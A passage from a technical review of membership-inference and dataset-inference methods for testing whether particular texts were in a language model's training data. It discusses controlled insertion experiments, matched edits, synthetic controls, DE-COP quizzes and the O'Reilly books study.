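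Researchers can also randomize the training data themselves. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, in two versions. The standard version used an ordinary web collection. The other used the same collection plus book passages, biographies and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies come from the same sources as the rest, so they form a natural control set.

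Banaei and colleagues applied the idea in the rerun of OLMo 2 1B described earlier, with the Allen Institute's original model as the twin. Most of their documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The team searched 8.3 tebibytes of published training data for passages of 40 or more words shared with the candidates meant to be new to the model, and replaced 156 of those candidates.

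Within each source, the team grouped documents by length, sorted them by difficulty and paired neighbours. It measured difficulty by how well the model predicted a document before the stage began. For each of the 7,814 pairs, a coin flip decided which document entered training and which stayed out. Anything the matching had missed, such as fame or quality of writing, was therefore equally likely to favour either group.

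Let ℓ(d) be the average log-probability per token of document d, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The gain of a document is the difference between the newly trained model and the twin:

τ(d) = ℓ_new(d) − ℓ_twin(d).

The within-pair estimator subtracts the gain of the partner that stayed out and averages over all N pairs:

τ̂ = (1/N) · Σ [τ(dᵢ, in) − τ(dᵢ, out)], summed over i = 1 … N.

Suppose an inserted paper has an average log-probability of −2.300 under the twin and −2.235 under the new model, a gain of 0.065. Its partner goes from −2.310 to −2.268, a gain of 0.042, although neither model trained on it. The pair contributes the difference between these gains, 0.023, to the average. These numbers are invented, but they are typical of the arXiv papers in the study.

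The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that the search had found to be new to the model and that training used once. The estimate was +0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0212 to 0.0229, and in 85.4% of pairs the inserted document gained more than its partner. If insertion had no effect, each pair's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the team flipped the signs at random 100,000 times. They never got an average as large as the real one. One exposure almost certainly has an effect on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect.

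How much of this an investigator can recover depends on her comparison model. The table gives results for separating inserted documents from their partners, with one threshold for all sources. The last column gives the number of pairs she would need to test a whole collection.

| Comparison model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain loss | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| None, best score tried | 0.566 | 1.6% | – |
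| Published checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data and recipe in another random order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The best score without a comparison model takes the log-probability of each token and subtracts the value expected from the model's own probabilities at that position. Every score without a comparison model stayed within 0.07 of chance. Banaei and colleagues conclude that such scores mainly measure how hard a text is to predict, so they do little to separate members from non-members when both are equally hard. This would also explain why the same scores do well on date splits, where the newer texts are harder to predict.

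The model trained in a different random order did nearly as well as the twin, which suggests that an investigator does not need to reproduce a training run exactly. But she would still need the developer's data and training recipe, and she has neither for a closed model.

### A single document and a collection

In the earlier example with 100 members among 1,000 documents, most accusations were false, and rarer members make this worse. If π is the share of members among the documents tested, the precision, or share of flagged documents that really are members, is

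precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR].

If 200 of 100,000 documents (0.2%) are members, the test with the exact twin flags about 8 of them (3.8%) and about 998 of the 99,800 non-members (1%). About 8 of the 1,006 flagged documents are members, a precision of 0.8%. Precision is 17% when 5% of the documents are members and 79% when half are.

A single threshold for all sources has to be high enough for arXiv papers, whose non-members score highest, so it misses many members from other sources. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the overall TPR to 16.5%. The TPR was 52.0% for Stack Exchange posts and 5.5% for full-length arXiv papers. Dividing each score by an estimate of its noise raised the overall TPR to 31.4%, but even that gives a precision of only about 6% when 0.2% of the documents are members.

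Evidence about a collection accumulates much faster. The average of 13 pairs has a typical error of 0.0309/√13, or about 0.009, while the expected effect is 0.0221. With the twin, a test on 13 pairs with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the effect in about 80% of cases (the test's power). With only the published checkpoint, the test needs 87 pairs to reach the same power. Banaei and colleagues planned their main score in advance but added the collection test and the separate thresholds later, so those figures need confirmation on another model.

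The figure of 13 also assumes that every document has a matched partner that the developer did not use. A newspaper whose entire archive is online has no such partners. It cannot make up for this by testing more articles, because that reduces random error but not any systematic difference between the two sets.

### Gains in text that neither model trained on

For outsiders, the most important result is that documents left out of the training data also gained. The arXiv papers whose partners were inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token, and a separate pool of arXiv papers that never took part in a coin flip gained 0.0440. If the inserted documents had affected only themselves, the average gain for their partners would have been about zero. Being in the training data added a smaller gain of 0.0232.

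| Documents that neither model trained on | Average gain |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers paired with inserted ones | +0.0421 |
| Wikipedia pages | +0.0107 |
| Stack Exchange posts | +0.0066 |

Banaei and colleagues call this spillover. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, so the new model was trained on more scientific prose than the twin. Small technical differences between the two runs may account for part of the gain, but the inserted text is the likelier cause, since the gain was largest on the source that supplied most of it. Also, two of the Allen Institute's own runs, which used the same data in different orders, differed by only 0.0001 on average. Among the smaller sources, however, the gain did not follow the amount of inserted text, so nobody can use these figures to predict spillover elsewhere.

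Nearly two thirds of the total gain on an inserted arXiv paper would have occurred even if the paper had been left out of the training data. An investigator who saw only the total would take it as strong evidence that the paper was included. Similarly, if a developer trained a new model on one newspaper's archive, the model would probably predict a rival newspaper's articles better than the old model did, even if the developer had never trained on them, because both newspapers reported the same events in much the same style.

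To measure how badly a wrong control can mislead, the team compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, none of which had been in the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. More papers would not have helped, because the two sources had gained by different amounts.

Another of the study's own comparisons failed because it used mismatched text formats. For 278 pairs, the team inserted a paper's text as extracted from its LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, but scored the partner as text extracted from a PDF. The comparison gave an AUC of 0.627, which looks like modest evidence of membership. But the twin's loss alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, even though the twin had trained on neither document, because PDF text contains different symbols and line breaks. When the team scored both documents in the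 same format, the twin's AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF.

Format also affects how much of a real trace an investigator can detect. When the team inserted papers as LaTeX but scored them as PDFs, only about 35% of the effect remained (confidence interval 10% to 53%). Earlier tests by Duan and colleagues were even more sensitive to changes in the text. When they replaced one token in a member with a random token, the tests classified the altered text as a non-member nearly every time. A newspaper does not know how a developer cleaned its pages, so the version it tests may differ from the version in the training data.

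### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

To study repetition, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 nats per token at 32 copies. The table shows the range in which individual papers become detectable.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
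| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

For two or more copies there were only about 100 pairs at each level, so one or two papers set the threshold and the detection rates are rough. Precision still depends on the base rate, and at eight copies and a prevalence of 0.2% it is only 13%. Even so, a news agency report that appeared on eight websites is a far better candidate for a test than an article that appeared once.

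Wei and colleagues found that the trace a text leaves in a model depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data. A password that appears once in 100 billion tokens leaves a stronger trace than the same password appearing once in 500 billion. Their models also forgot text that appeared only early in training.

Banaei and colleagues could track this forgetting during training because both runs had saved 24 checkpoints. A document's effect was zero until training reached it, then jumped, then faded. For documents in the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 updates, the average peak was 0.0843 nats per token, and 21% of it remained at the end. For documents after update 20,000, the average peak was 0.0217, and 82% remained. Early documents had larger peaks because the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, started high and fell steadily to zero.

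Both groups therefore finished with an effect of about 0.018. A researcher with only the final model would see almost no difference between early and late documents and might conclude that the model forgets nothing. The balance depends on the learning rate schedule, and other schedules could favour early or late text.

The average effect fell to 70% of its original size after fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and recovered to 89% after the second. Detection declined more than the average effect. The AUC with the twin fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and for Stack Exchange posts it fell from 0.962 to 0.745. The set of documents with the strongest traces also changed, since the within-pair differences before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. Post-training is therefore likely to preserve averages over a collection better than the ranking of individual documents.

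### From a small open model to a closed one

The coin-flip study covers one model with 1 billion parameters at one late stage of its training, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. Closed models are much larger. *OLMo-Detect* provides some evidence about larger models, because it tests OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its members and non-members have similar vocabularies and, where the data allowed, similar dates and quality. A blind classifier scored about 0.50 on them.

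The best attack, which divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, had an average AUC of 0.68. The average AUC of the attacks that need no labelled examples rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 at 13 billion parameters, then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. Much of the attacks' success came from purpose-built sets of mathematics problems. The more effective attacks averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 0.62 on ordinary web pages. Model size alone does not seem to make ordinary documents easy to detect.

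These AUCs are higher than those Banaei and colleagues found without a comparison model, and the control may partly explain the difference. OLMo-Detect does not match texts on difficulty. It also discards non-members that share a fifth or more of their longer word sequences with the training data, but does not filter members this way. Duan and colleagues had shown that such a one-sided filter can raise the AUC by itself. A blind classifier that counts words cannot measure how much a text resembles the rest of the training data, so the baseline of 0.50 does not rule out this effect.

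The same benchmark shows that a poor control can make a test look better or worse than it is. Replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29, and the AUC of the compression score fell by 0.31.

Banaei and colleagues computed every score from exact token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. An investigator can instead estimate the probabilities by sampling words, as in the text-only methods described earlier, but this adds noise. If the true word has a probability of 0.4 and the investigator counts how often it appears in ten samples, the typical error in its estimated log-probability is about 0.39 nats. Averaged over a 32-word excerpt, the error is about 0.07 nats per word, roughly three times the effect of a single exposure in the OLMo 2 study.

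## Pairing texts that differ in as little as possible

Banaei and colleagues could give each inserted document a matched partner because they controlled the training run and chose which of the two to insert by coin flip. An outsider can only test the model after training, when a newspaper's whole archive may already be in the data. She can still make a partner for each article by altering it. If she changes one word in a sentence, the new version has the same author, date, topic and length as the original, and it probably isn't in any model's training data. Two items that are alike in everything that matters except exposure are a *matched pair*. Such pairs would remove most of the differences that spoil date splits, but changing a word also changes how natural the sentence is.

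### What a changed word measures

Nik Khah tried one-word edits on OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data anyone can search. The public index infini-gram counts how often an exact sequence of words occurs in either collection. The test sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from six out-of-copyright novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby Dick*. They were taken from the middle of each book because the opening lines of novels are widely quoted. For 92 of them, Nik Khah replaced one word with a near-synonym (such as "house" with "cottage") and confirmed that the edited sentence did not appear in the index.

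The original had a lower loss than its edit in more than 90% of pairs at every model size. The median gap was roughly 0.4 nats per token, so the model gave the original's tokens, on average, about 1.5 times the probability it gave the edit's. If memory caused the gap, the gap should grow with the number of copies of the sentence. In the 1B and 7B models, it was the same, within noise, for sentences that appeared once and sentences that appeared a hundred times. In the 13B model, it rose from 0.33 nats for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.57 nats for those with 100 to 999, but the intervals overlap.

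Nik Khah concludes that the gap measures the author's word choice. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", which suits its sentence better than "rather a week", so a model trained on a lot of English will give her version a higher probability even if the novel wasn't in its training data. This effect is nearly 20 times as large as the 0.022 nats that Banaei and colleagues measured for a single exposure.

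The close matching makes the error worse. When Nik Khah pooled the sentences and used low loss to separate members from non-members, the AUC was only 0.60, because sentences differ so much in difficulty. On the same data, a test that compared each original with its own edit would be right more than 90% of the time, and it would do just as well on sentences with a single copy.

One-word edits also cause an error in the opposite direction. An edited sentence is nearly a copy of the original, so a model trained on the original has learned most of the edit too. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* measures this effect using 200 news articles that had circulated in several slightly different versions. The experiments fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with and without each article and its variants. When the training data included only the variants, a likelihood ratio attack with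 a nominal false positive rate of 1% classified the absent article as a member 99.7% of the time. For articles with no variants, the error rate was 1% to 2%.

Fine-tuning on a small collection leaves much stronger traces than pretraining does, so 99.7% is probably an extreme figure. But when an investigator uses one-word edits, the author's better word choice makes the gap too large and the shared wording makes it too small, and the investigator can't tell which error is larger.

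She could avoid the shared wording by using different sentences, but then differences in style become a problem again. In the comparison described earlier, where new controls raised a detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.94, the median loss was 1.90 nats per token for the twelve famous lines, 2.69 for their edits, and 3.57 for the newly composed prose. Nik Khah could not tell whether the composed prose had a higher loss than the edits because it was modern or because the edits still contained most of a famous line. With the 13B model, both control sets gave an AUC of 1.0, so the 0.11 difference appeared only with the 1B model.

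### The same sentence in two models

Word choice stops mattering if the sentence stays the same and the model changes. Nik Khah gave each sentence to an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, and computed two differences:

D_loss(x) = L_OLMo(x) − L_Pythia(x)

D_copies(x) = log(1 + c_OLMo(x)) − log(1 + c_Pythia(x))

Here L is the loss per token and c is the number of exact copies in that family's training data. Both families are tested on the same sentence, so the effects of its length, quality and difficulty cancel to the extent that they are the same for both families. If exposure lowers the loss, D_loss should fall as D_copies rises.

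The design requires sentences that are common in one collection and rare in the other. Many sentences fit, because across 747 sentences, the counts in the two collections had a rank correlation of only 0.15. A sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in OLMo 2's data and ten times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred five times in OLMo 2's data and fourteen times in Pythia's.

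Most of this variation is between books, which could confound the comparison. Suppose OLMo 2 predicts Herman Melville's prose better than Pythia does because of something else in its training data, such as more nineteenth-century writing. Since *Moby Dick* is also more common in OLMo 2's data, that advantage would look like an effect of exposure to the book. To avoid this, Nik Khah subtracted each book's average from both differences, so that sentences from *Moby Dick* were compared only with each other.

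| Models compared | Correlation within books (747 sentences) | Correlation between books (6 books) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B | −0.084 (p = 0.016) | −0.94 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B | −0.065 (p = 0.067) | −0.49 |

The within-book correlation has the expected sign but explains less than 1% of the variation in loss. The between-book correlation is strong, at −0.94, but it rests on six points, and any difference in how the two families handle particular authors could produce it without memorisation. Larger models memorise more, so a memorisation effect should have been stronger in the larger pair. It was weaker, although the uncertainty is too great to establish a trend. Nik Khah also ran the larger models at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise and may have weakened both of their correlations.

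Outsiders can't apply this design directly to closed models, because it requires losses from both models and how many times each text appears in both training sets. They can only compare two closed models that they suspect had different exposure, and guess at what they can't measure.

### Famous sentences

The strong traces in Nik Khah's data all come from the twelve famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies in OLMo 2's data. Their gap over the edited versions was 0.55 nats per token in the 1B model, 0.79 in the 7B model and 0.93 in the 13B model. But famous lines are common in both OLMo 2's and Pythia's data. All twelve were more frequent in OLMo 2's, and the ratio between the two counts varied about sixfold, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences, so the two-model design provides little variation in exposure. An exact count also misses the many misquotations, parodies and commentaries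 of a famous line.

The growth with model size is the best evidence that memory plays a part, because all three models were tested on the same twelve lines, so the lines' fame was constant. The gap rose clearly with the number of copies across all the pairs only in the 13B model (rank correlation 0.206, p = 0.039). Twelve famous lines are too few for this to be more than a hint.

The threshold of about a thousand copies depends on how densely the copies are spread through the training data and how late in training they appear, so an investigator can't assume it holds for a closed model. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, only 32 copies raised the log-probability by 0.73 nats per token, but they were spread over just 50 billion tokens. The same density over the 4 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's main pretraining would take about 2,600 copies. The 32 copies also came late in training,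 so the model had less time to forget them.

Zhang and colleagues use an imaginary case to show that even a perfectly matched pair can mislead when the text is famous. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". The published book and a copy with the other name would then differ only in a randomly chosen name. If a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model will still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it has learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. A fair control would require replacing the name across the whole web and retraining the model. The newspaper has the same problem with its biggest stories, since other sites repeat their distinctive phrases.

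### Controls written by another model

Paraphrases share far less wording with the original than one-word edits do. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, exposure to paraphrases with few words in common caused false accusations in 10% of cases at a nominal FPR of 5%, which is much lower than 99.7%. Language models can also write paraphrases cheaply in any quantity. But a language model writes by choosing probable words, so its output tends to have a low loss, as training text does.

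Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) measured the consequence in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*. They tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model, on members and non-members from the MIMIR benchmark. They then replaced the non-members with continuations that other models wrote from the first 30 tokens of each one. The table shows AUCs for Wikipedia text.

| Source of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% Prob | Loss divided by compressed size |
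|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.657 | 0.650 | 0.623 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.387 | 0.332 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.198 | 0.169 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.958 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the machine-written text looked more like training data than the real training data did. A newspaper that used machine-written controls like these would wrongly conclude that the developer had left its archive out of the training data. The effect was smaller for scientific papers, where the loss still gave an AUC of 0.613 against text from GPT-3.5.

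The compression score in the last column also detects machine-written text, though in this case the error favours the accuser. Naseh and Mireshghallah describe the score as more robust because it stays above 0.5, but the members and the model are the same in every row, so the rise from 0.623 to 0.958 can only come from the controls. Machine-written text compresses better than human text, and dividing by a smaller compressed size raises the controls' scores.

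There is a theoretical reason for the confusion. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealised conditions the same quantity is optimal for both tasks:

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_H(x),

where P_M(x) is the probability that the model assigns to text x and P_H(x) is the probability that human writing produces it. For detecting machine-written text this is natural, since it compares how readily the model and a person would write x. For membership, imagine a model that reproduces the exact frequencies of the texts in its training set. Suppose human writing would be expected to put two copies of x in a set of that size, and the model's probability for x implies six. The ratio is 3, so these six copies are three times as likely if somebody deliberately included x as if all of them arrived by chance.

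Real models do not reproduce frequencies exactly, so Koike and colleagues also ranked 15 methods on membership inference and on detecting machine-written text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.66, or 0.78 among the ten methods that were best at membership inference. Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, came first on both tasks.

Naseh and Mireshghallah tested continuations rather than paraphrases. They warn that paraphrased and translated text could mislead in the same way. This seems likely, but the size of the effect may differ because a paraphrase has to follow what a human wrote.

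### Asking the model to pick the original

An investigator with text-only access can't compute any of these scores, but she can turn the pair into a multiple-choice question. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests books this way. For each passage, Claude 2.0 writes three paraphrases, and the model under test must say which of the four versions is the book's exact text. Models favour some answer letters over others, so the investigator asks each question in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages give 720 answers, and the book's score is the share that are correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

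A model could score above 25% without having trained on the book, because it may be able to tell human writing from a paraphrase. Duarte and colleagues therefore compare each suspect book with books published in 2023 or later, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. The paraphrases control for content, and the newer books control for general skill at the quiz.

The study tested 165 books, with many bestsellers among the older ones. On five models that gave some access to token probabilities, the quiz had an average AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.840 for Min-K% Prob. ChatGPT answered 72% of the questions about the older books correctly, and Claude 2.1 answered 73%. When asked to continue a passage instead, the same two models succeeded at most 8% of the time. A quiz is much more sensitive than asking for the text, but it also gives the model more ways to succeed without having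 trained on the book.

Ten people who took the quiz got 34% right and did better on the newer books. This is some evidence that the paraphrases of older books were not easier to spot, although several of the ten were not native speakers and may have struggled with older English. The AUC for Claude 2.1 also varied with the model that wrote the paraphrases. It was 0.948 with paraphrases by the closely related Claude 2.0 and 0.884 with paraphrases by ChatGPT. Duarte and colleagues also acknowledge that people quote and discuss bestsellers all over the internet, which may raise a model's score on the older books even if the developer never trained it on the books themselves.

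Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, use word-level edits as the wrong answers and add a fifth option, "none of the provided options". They test benchmark questions and other dataset items rather than books. To deal with position bias, they first run the quiz with four edits and no original. On 100 items from a news dataset, GPT-4 chose A 29 times and "none" 71 times, and never chose B, C or D. It chose B 88 times when they put the originals there, but never when they put fresh edits there instead.

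This rules out position as the explanation but not word choice, since the original is still the only option in the author's own words. In a more informative check, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two recent datasets, then quizzed them on those items and on others from the same datasets. The models chose the original for 70% to 87% of the items they had trained on and at most 5% of the others. The "none" option evidently kept these two models from choosing on style alone. The check did not include GPT-4, a stronger model that wrote the edits and chose the original for up to 95% of items in public benchmarks, so GPT-4 may still have recognised its own substitutions.

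A test can also work without wrong answers. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) hide one word that a small reference model finds hard to predict from the context, and ask the closed model to fill it in. When the hidden words were characters' names in passages from BookMIA, 82% of the passages flagged as training data for GPT-4 were from the older, famous books. But a model could learn such names from an encyclopedia. The method did worse on 100 *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. At its most precise, 70% of the articles it flagged were from the lawsuit, compared with about 50% for guessing, and it found only 14% of the lawsuit articles. The controls were CNN articles from 2023, which differ from the lawsuit articles in both publisher and date.

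### The O'Reilly books

In the best-known application of DE-COP to a closed model, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media. Tim O'Reilly is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. The publisher makes chapters one and four free to read, along with the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, and charges for the rest, so they could test free and paywalled text from the same books, 13,962 paragraphs in all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases.

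They excluded two books set aside for calibration and any book published in the year of a model's training cutoff. This left 26 books for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 24 for the other two models. Of those 24, 19 came out before the cutoff and only 5 after it. Each book's score is the average share of correct answers over its paragraphs. The AUC (AUROC in the study) then compares the scores of the older and newer books.

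| Model | Training cutoff | Correct answers on newer books | AUC for paywalled text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 31% | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 57% | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 78% | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) |

The middle column shows why DE-COP needs the newer books. GPT-4o picked the true passage 78% of the time even in books published after its cutoff. An investigator who compared that figure with the 25% expected from guessing would conclude that OpenAI had trained the model on books that had not yet been published.

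With 19 older and 5 newer books, there are 95 possible pairs, and an AUC of 0.82 means the older book scored higher in about 78 of them. When Rosenblat and colleagues shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC that high. The AUC also depends on the scoring rule. Duarte and colleagues had first converted each score to a yes or no at the threshold that best separated the groups. Applying their rule to the same answers raises GPT-4o Mini's AUC from 0.56 to 0.66, because the threshold is fitted to the same data used to calculate the AUC.

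### The smaller model as a control

The comparison between older and newer books is still a date split. Each passage is compared only with paraphrases of itself, so a reference to a recent event can't directly reveal which version is the original. But the originals might be easier to spot in older books for some reason unrelated to training. Rosenblat and colleagues test for this with GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o and answered questions on the same books. If the older originals were easier for any model to spot, GPT-4o Mini should also have done better on them, but its AUC was close to chance.

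This is reasonable evidence against crude faults in the material. If Claude had paraphrased the older books clumsily, GPT-4o Mini should have detected this, since it answered well above chance on the quiz as a whole. A comparison of three paraphrasers on a smaller sample supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.74 with Claude's paraphrases, 0.85 with Gemma 4's and 0.81 with Qwen 3.5's.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o Mini cannot rule out differences between the older and newer books that only a stronger model can exploit. GPT-4o probably knows more about the subjects of the older books, and each question names the book and its author. A model that knows a programming language well may notice when a paraphrase replaces a technical term with something no programmer would write, but this knowledge would help less with books on newer tools. Authors' use of AI could have a similar effect.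 ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and if some authors used such tools to draft or polish their 2024 books, the original passages would look more like paraphrases. A model that is good at recognising human prose would then lose more of its advantage on those books than a weaker one. There is no evidence that any of these authors used AI, but comparing the two models could not detect the effect if they did.

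GPT-4o Mini's result is also hard to interpret. Smaller models memorise less, so it might score near chance even if OpenAI had trained it on every book. Testing text known to be in both models' training data would show whether the quiz can detect exposure in GPT-4o Mini, but the study has no such positive control. The contrast between the two models is not stable either. GPT-4o Mini's AUC was 0.68 with Qwen's paraphrases and 0.79 on the last free paragraph before each paywall, where GPT-4o scored 0.80.

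Rosenblat and colleagues also tried false cutoff dates. If writing style drifted steadily, a split at an earlier date should separate the books about as well as the real cutoff does. The earlier splits gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for single paragraphs, compared with 0.635 for the real date. This counts against a gradual drift between 2020 and 2022, but not against a change that began later, because all five newer books date from 2024.

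Some false dates after the real cutoff separated the books better than the real one. This led the team to discover that two of the five "unseen" books had been partly available before the cutoff, through a programme that releases draft chapters early. One of them, *Building Green Software*, scored as high as the suspect books, and leaving it out raised GPT-4o's AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. If OpenAI trained on the drafts, the original estimate was too low. But the team found this explanation only after seeing the odd result, and removing both books would leave only three in the control group.

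GPT-4o's AUC was lower for free text (0.64) than for paywalled text (0.82), although a web crawler can collect free text more easily. The difference disappeared when Rosenblat and colleagues compared paragraphs on either side of the paywall, so the paywall itself explains little of it. The free text consists largely of chapter introductions, and their style may account for the difference.

GPT-4o's result is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI trained it on text from many of the older books, but only weak evidence of where that text came from. All the books were in LibGen, a large pirate library, but excerpts could also have reached OpenAI through quotations online or users who pasted them into ChatGPT. A better control would be books from 2020 to 2022 that OpenAI had no way to obtain, such as manuscripts that O'Reilly Media edited but never released.

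## Testing a whole collection against held-out data

With enough unreleased manuscripts as controls, an investigator could test O'Reilly Media's whole catalogue at once instead of one book at a time. This helps because averaging over many texts shrinks the random error but leaves any real difference as large as before. Suppose she scores n texts in each group, the scores have the same spread σ in both, and the group averages differ by δ. The difference is then about

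t = (δ/σ) · √(n/2)

times its own standard error. A score with an AUC of 0.52 is almost useless for a single text and corresponds to a δ/σ of about 0.07 if the scores are roughly normal. With 2,500 texts in each group, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still detect the difference about four times out of five. (The OLMo 2 experiment needed only 13 pairs because it had the exact twin for comparison.)

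The same arithmetic applies to differences that have nothing to do with training. If the control texts were slightly harder to predict and this alone produced an AUC of 0.52, testing the same 2,500 texts would lead to a false accusation about four times out of five. Larger collections therefore need better controls.

### Dataset inference step by step

The standard procedure, dataset inference, comes from Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They imagine an author who suspects that a company trained a model on her books. She gives a trusted arbiter a suspect set of passages from the published books and a held-out set that only she possesses, such as passages from rejected drafts. The arbiter also needs the model's loss, which a developer might have to reveal in a legal dispute even if its public API does not. The arbiter then does the following:

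1. Divide each set at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every passage. They include the loss, Min-K% Prob, and comparisons with altered copies and with reference models.
3. Using only the A halves, label suspect passages 0 and held-out passages 1, and fit a linear regression that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score a weight.
4. Apply the weights to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect passages have a lower average than the held-out ones.

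The regression is there because no single score works on every kind of text. With 52 scores it will always find some apparent difference in the passages it was fitted to, so the t-test has to use fresh ones. Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random divisions and combine the p-values as

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀).

For small values this is close to the sum, so ten results of 0.01 give 0.096, just under their threshold of 0.1.

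The test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution and that the developer has never had the held-out set. Maini and colleagues show that violating the first assumption can produce misleading results. They compared Wikipedia text from the Pile's validation portion with Wikipedia text written after 2023. The Pythia models had trained on neither set, but Min-K% Prob still separated the two with an AUC of 0.7.

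In the main experiment, the suspect passages came from the training portions of 20 parts of the Pile, and the held-out passages came from the matching validation portions. With 1,000 passages on each side, the p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts. A negative control compared two halves of each validation portion and produced no p-value below 0.1.

Many of the p-values in the main experiment were around 10⁻³⁰. With 1,000 passages a side, that implies an AUC of about 0.64 for the weighted score. This is surprisingly high, since single scores usually have AUCs close to 0.5 on random splits. The weighting may explain it, but so might some other difference between the Pile's training and validation portions. The negative control could not have detected such a difference, because both of its halves came from the validation portion.

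### Drafts and the effects of publication

A newspaper has plenty of unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why these drafts make a poor control. One is that editors correct, complete and restructure an article before it appears, so a model may predict the final version more easily than the draft even if it never trained on the final version. A draft that the editors hardly changed avoids this problem, but like a one-word edit, it shares most of its wording with the article, which hides part of the effect.

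The more serious objection is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. In their Harry Potter example, a model never trained on the books still assigns the published name a higher probability than "Leo Osborne". Randomly choosing which version to publish gives a known error rate only if the rest of the training data would have been the same whichever version came out.

The effect of publication depends on how widely people quoted and discussed the text. It is probably negligible for a council meeting report that nobody repeated, but such a report also leaves the weakest trace in a model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend planting random canaries, strings that carry no information and no reader will pass on.

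Held-out text is also hard to reuse, because once the arbiter has sent the drafts to a company's API, the company could train its next model on them.

### Synthetic held-out text

If drafts are unsuitable, the author might use finished but unpublished pieces as the held-out data. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested a favourable version of this with 1,400 posts by one blogger. They shuffled the posts, divided them into three groups, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on one group of 450. They then ran dataset inference on the other two groups, which the model had not trained on.

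The test should have found no difference, but it indicated training every time. The p-value was 0.002 with 5 snippets from each post and below 0.001 with 10 to 25 snippets. A classifier given only the text could barely tell the two groups apart, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59.

Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary. Shuffling balances topics only on average, over many posts. The t-test probably made matters worse because it treats every snippet as independent, and 25 snippets from one post are not. If snippets from the same post fell into both halves A and B, the regression could also have learned to recognise particular posts. Treating each post as one observation would probably have reduced the false alarms.

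Their own solution is to have a language model write the held-out set, but a classifier can often spot machine-written text. The table shows how well two classifiers separated real text from text generated in each of four ways.

| How the held-out text was written | AUC, word counts | AUC, small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrases a passage | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 continues a passage | 0.792 | 0.992 |
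| A model tuned to favour natural text | 0.502 | 0.589 |
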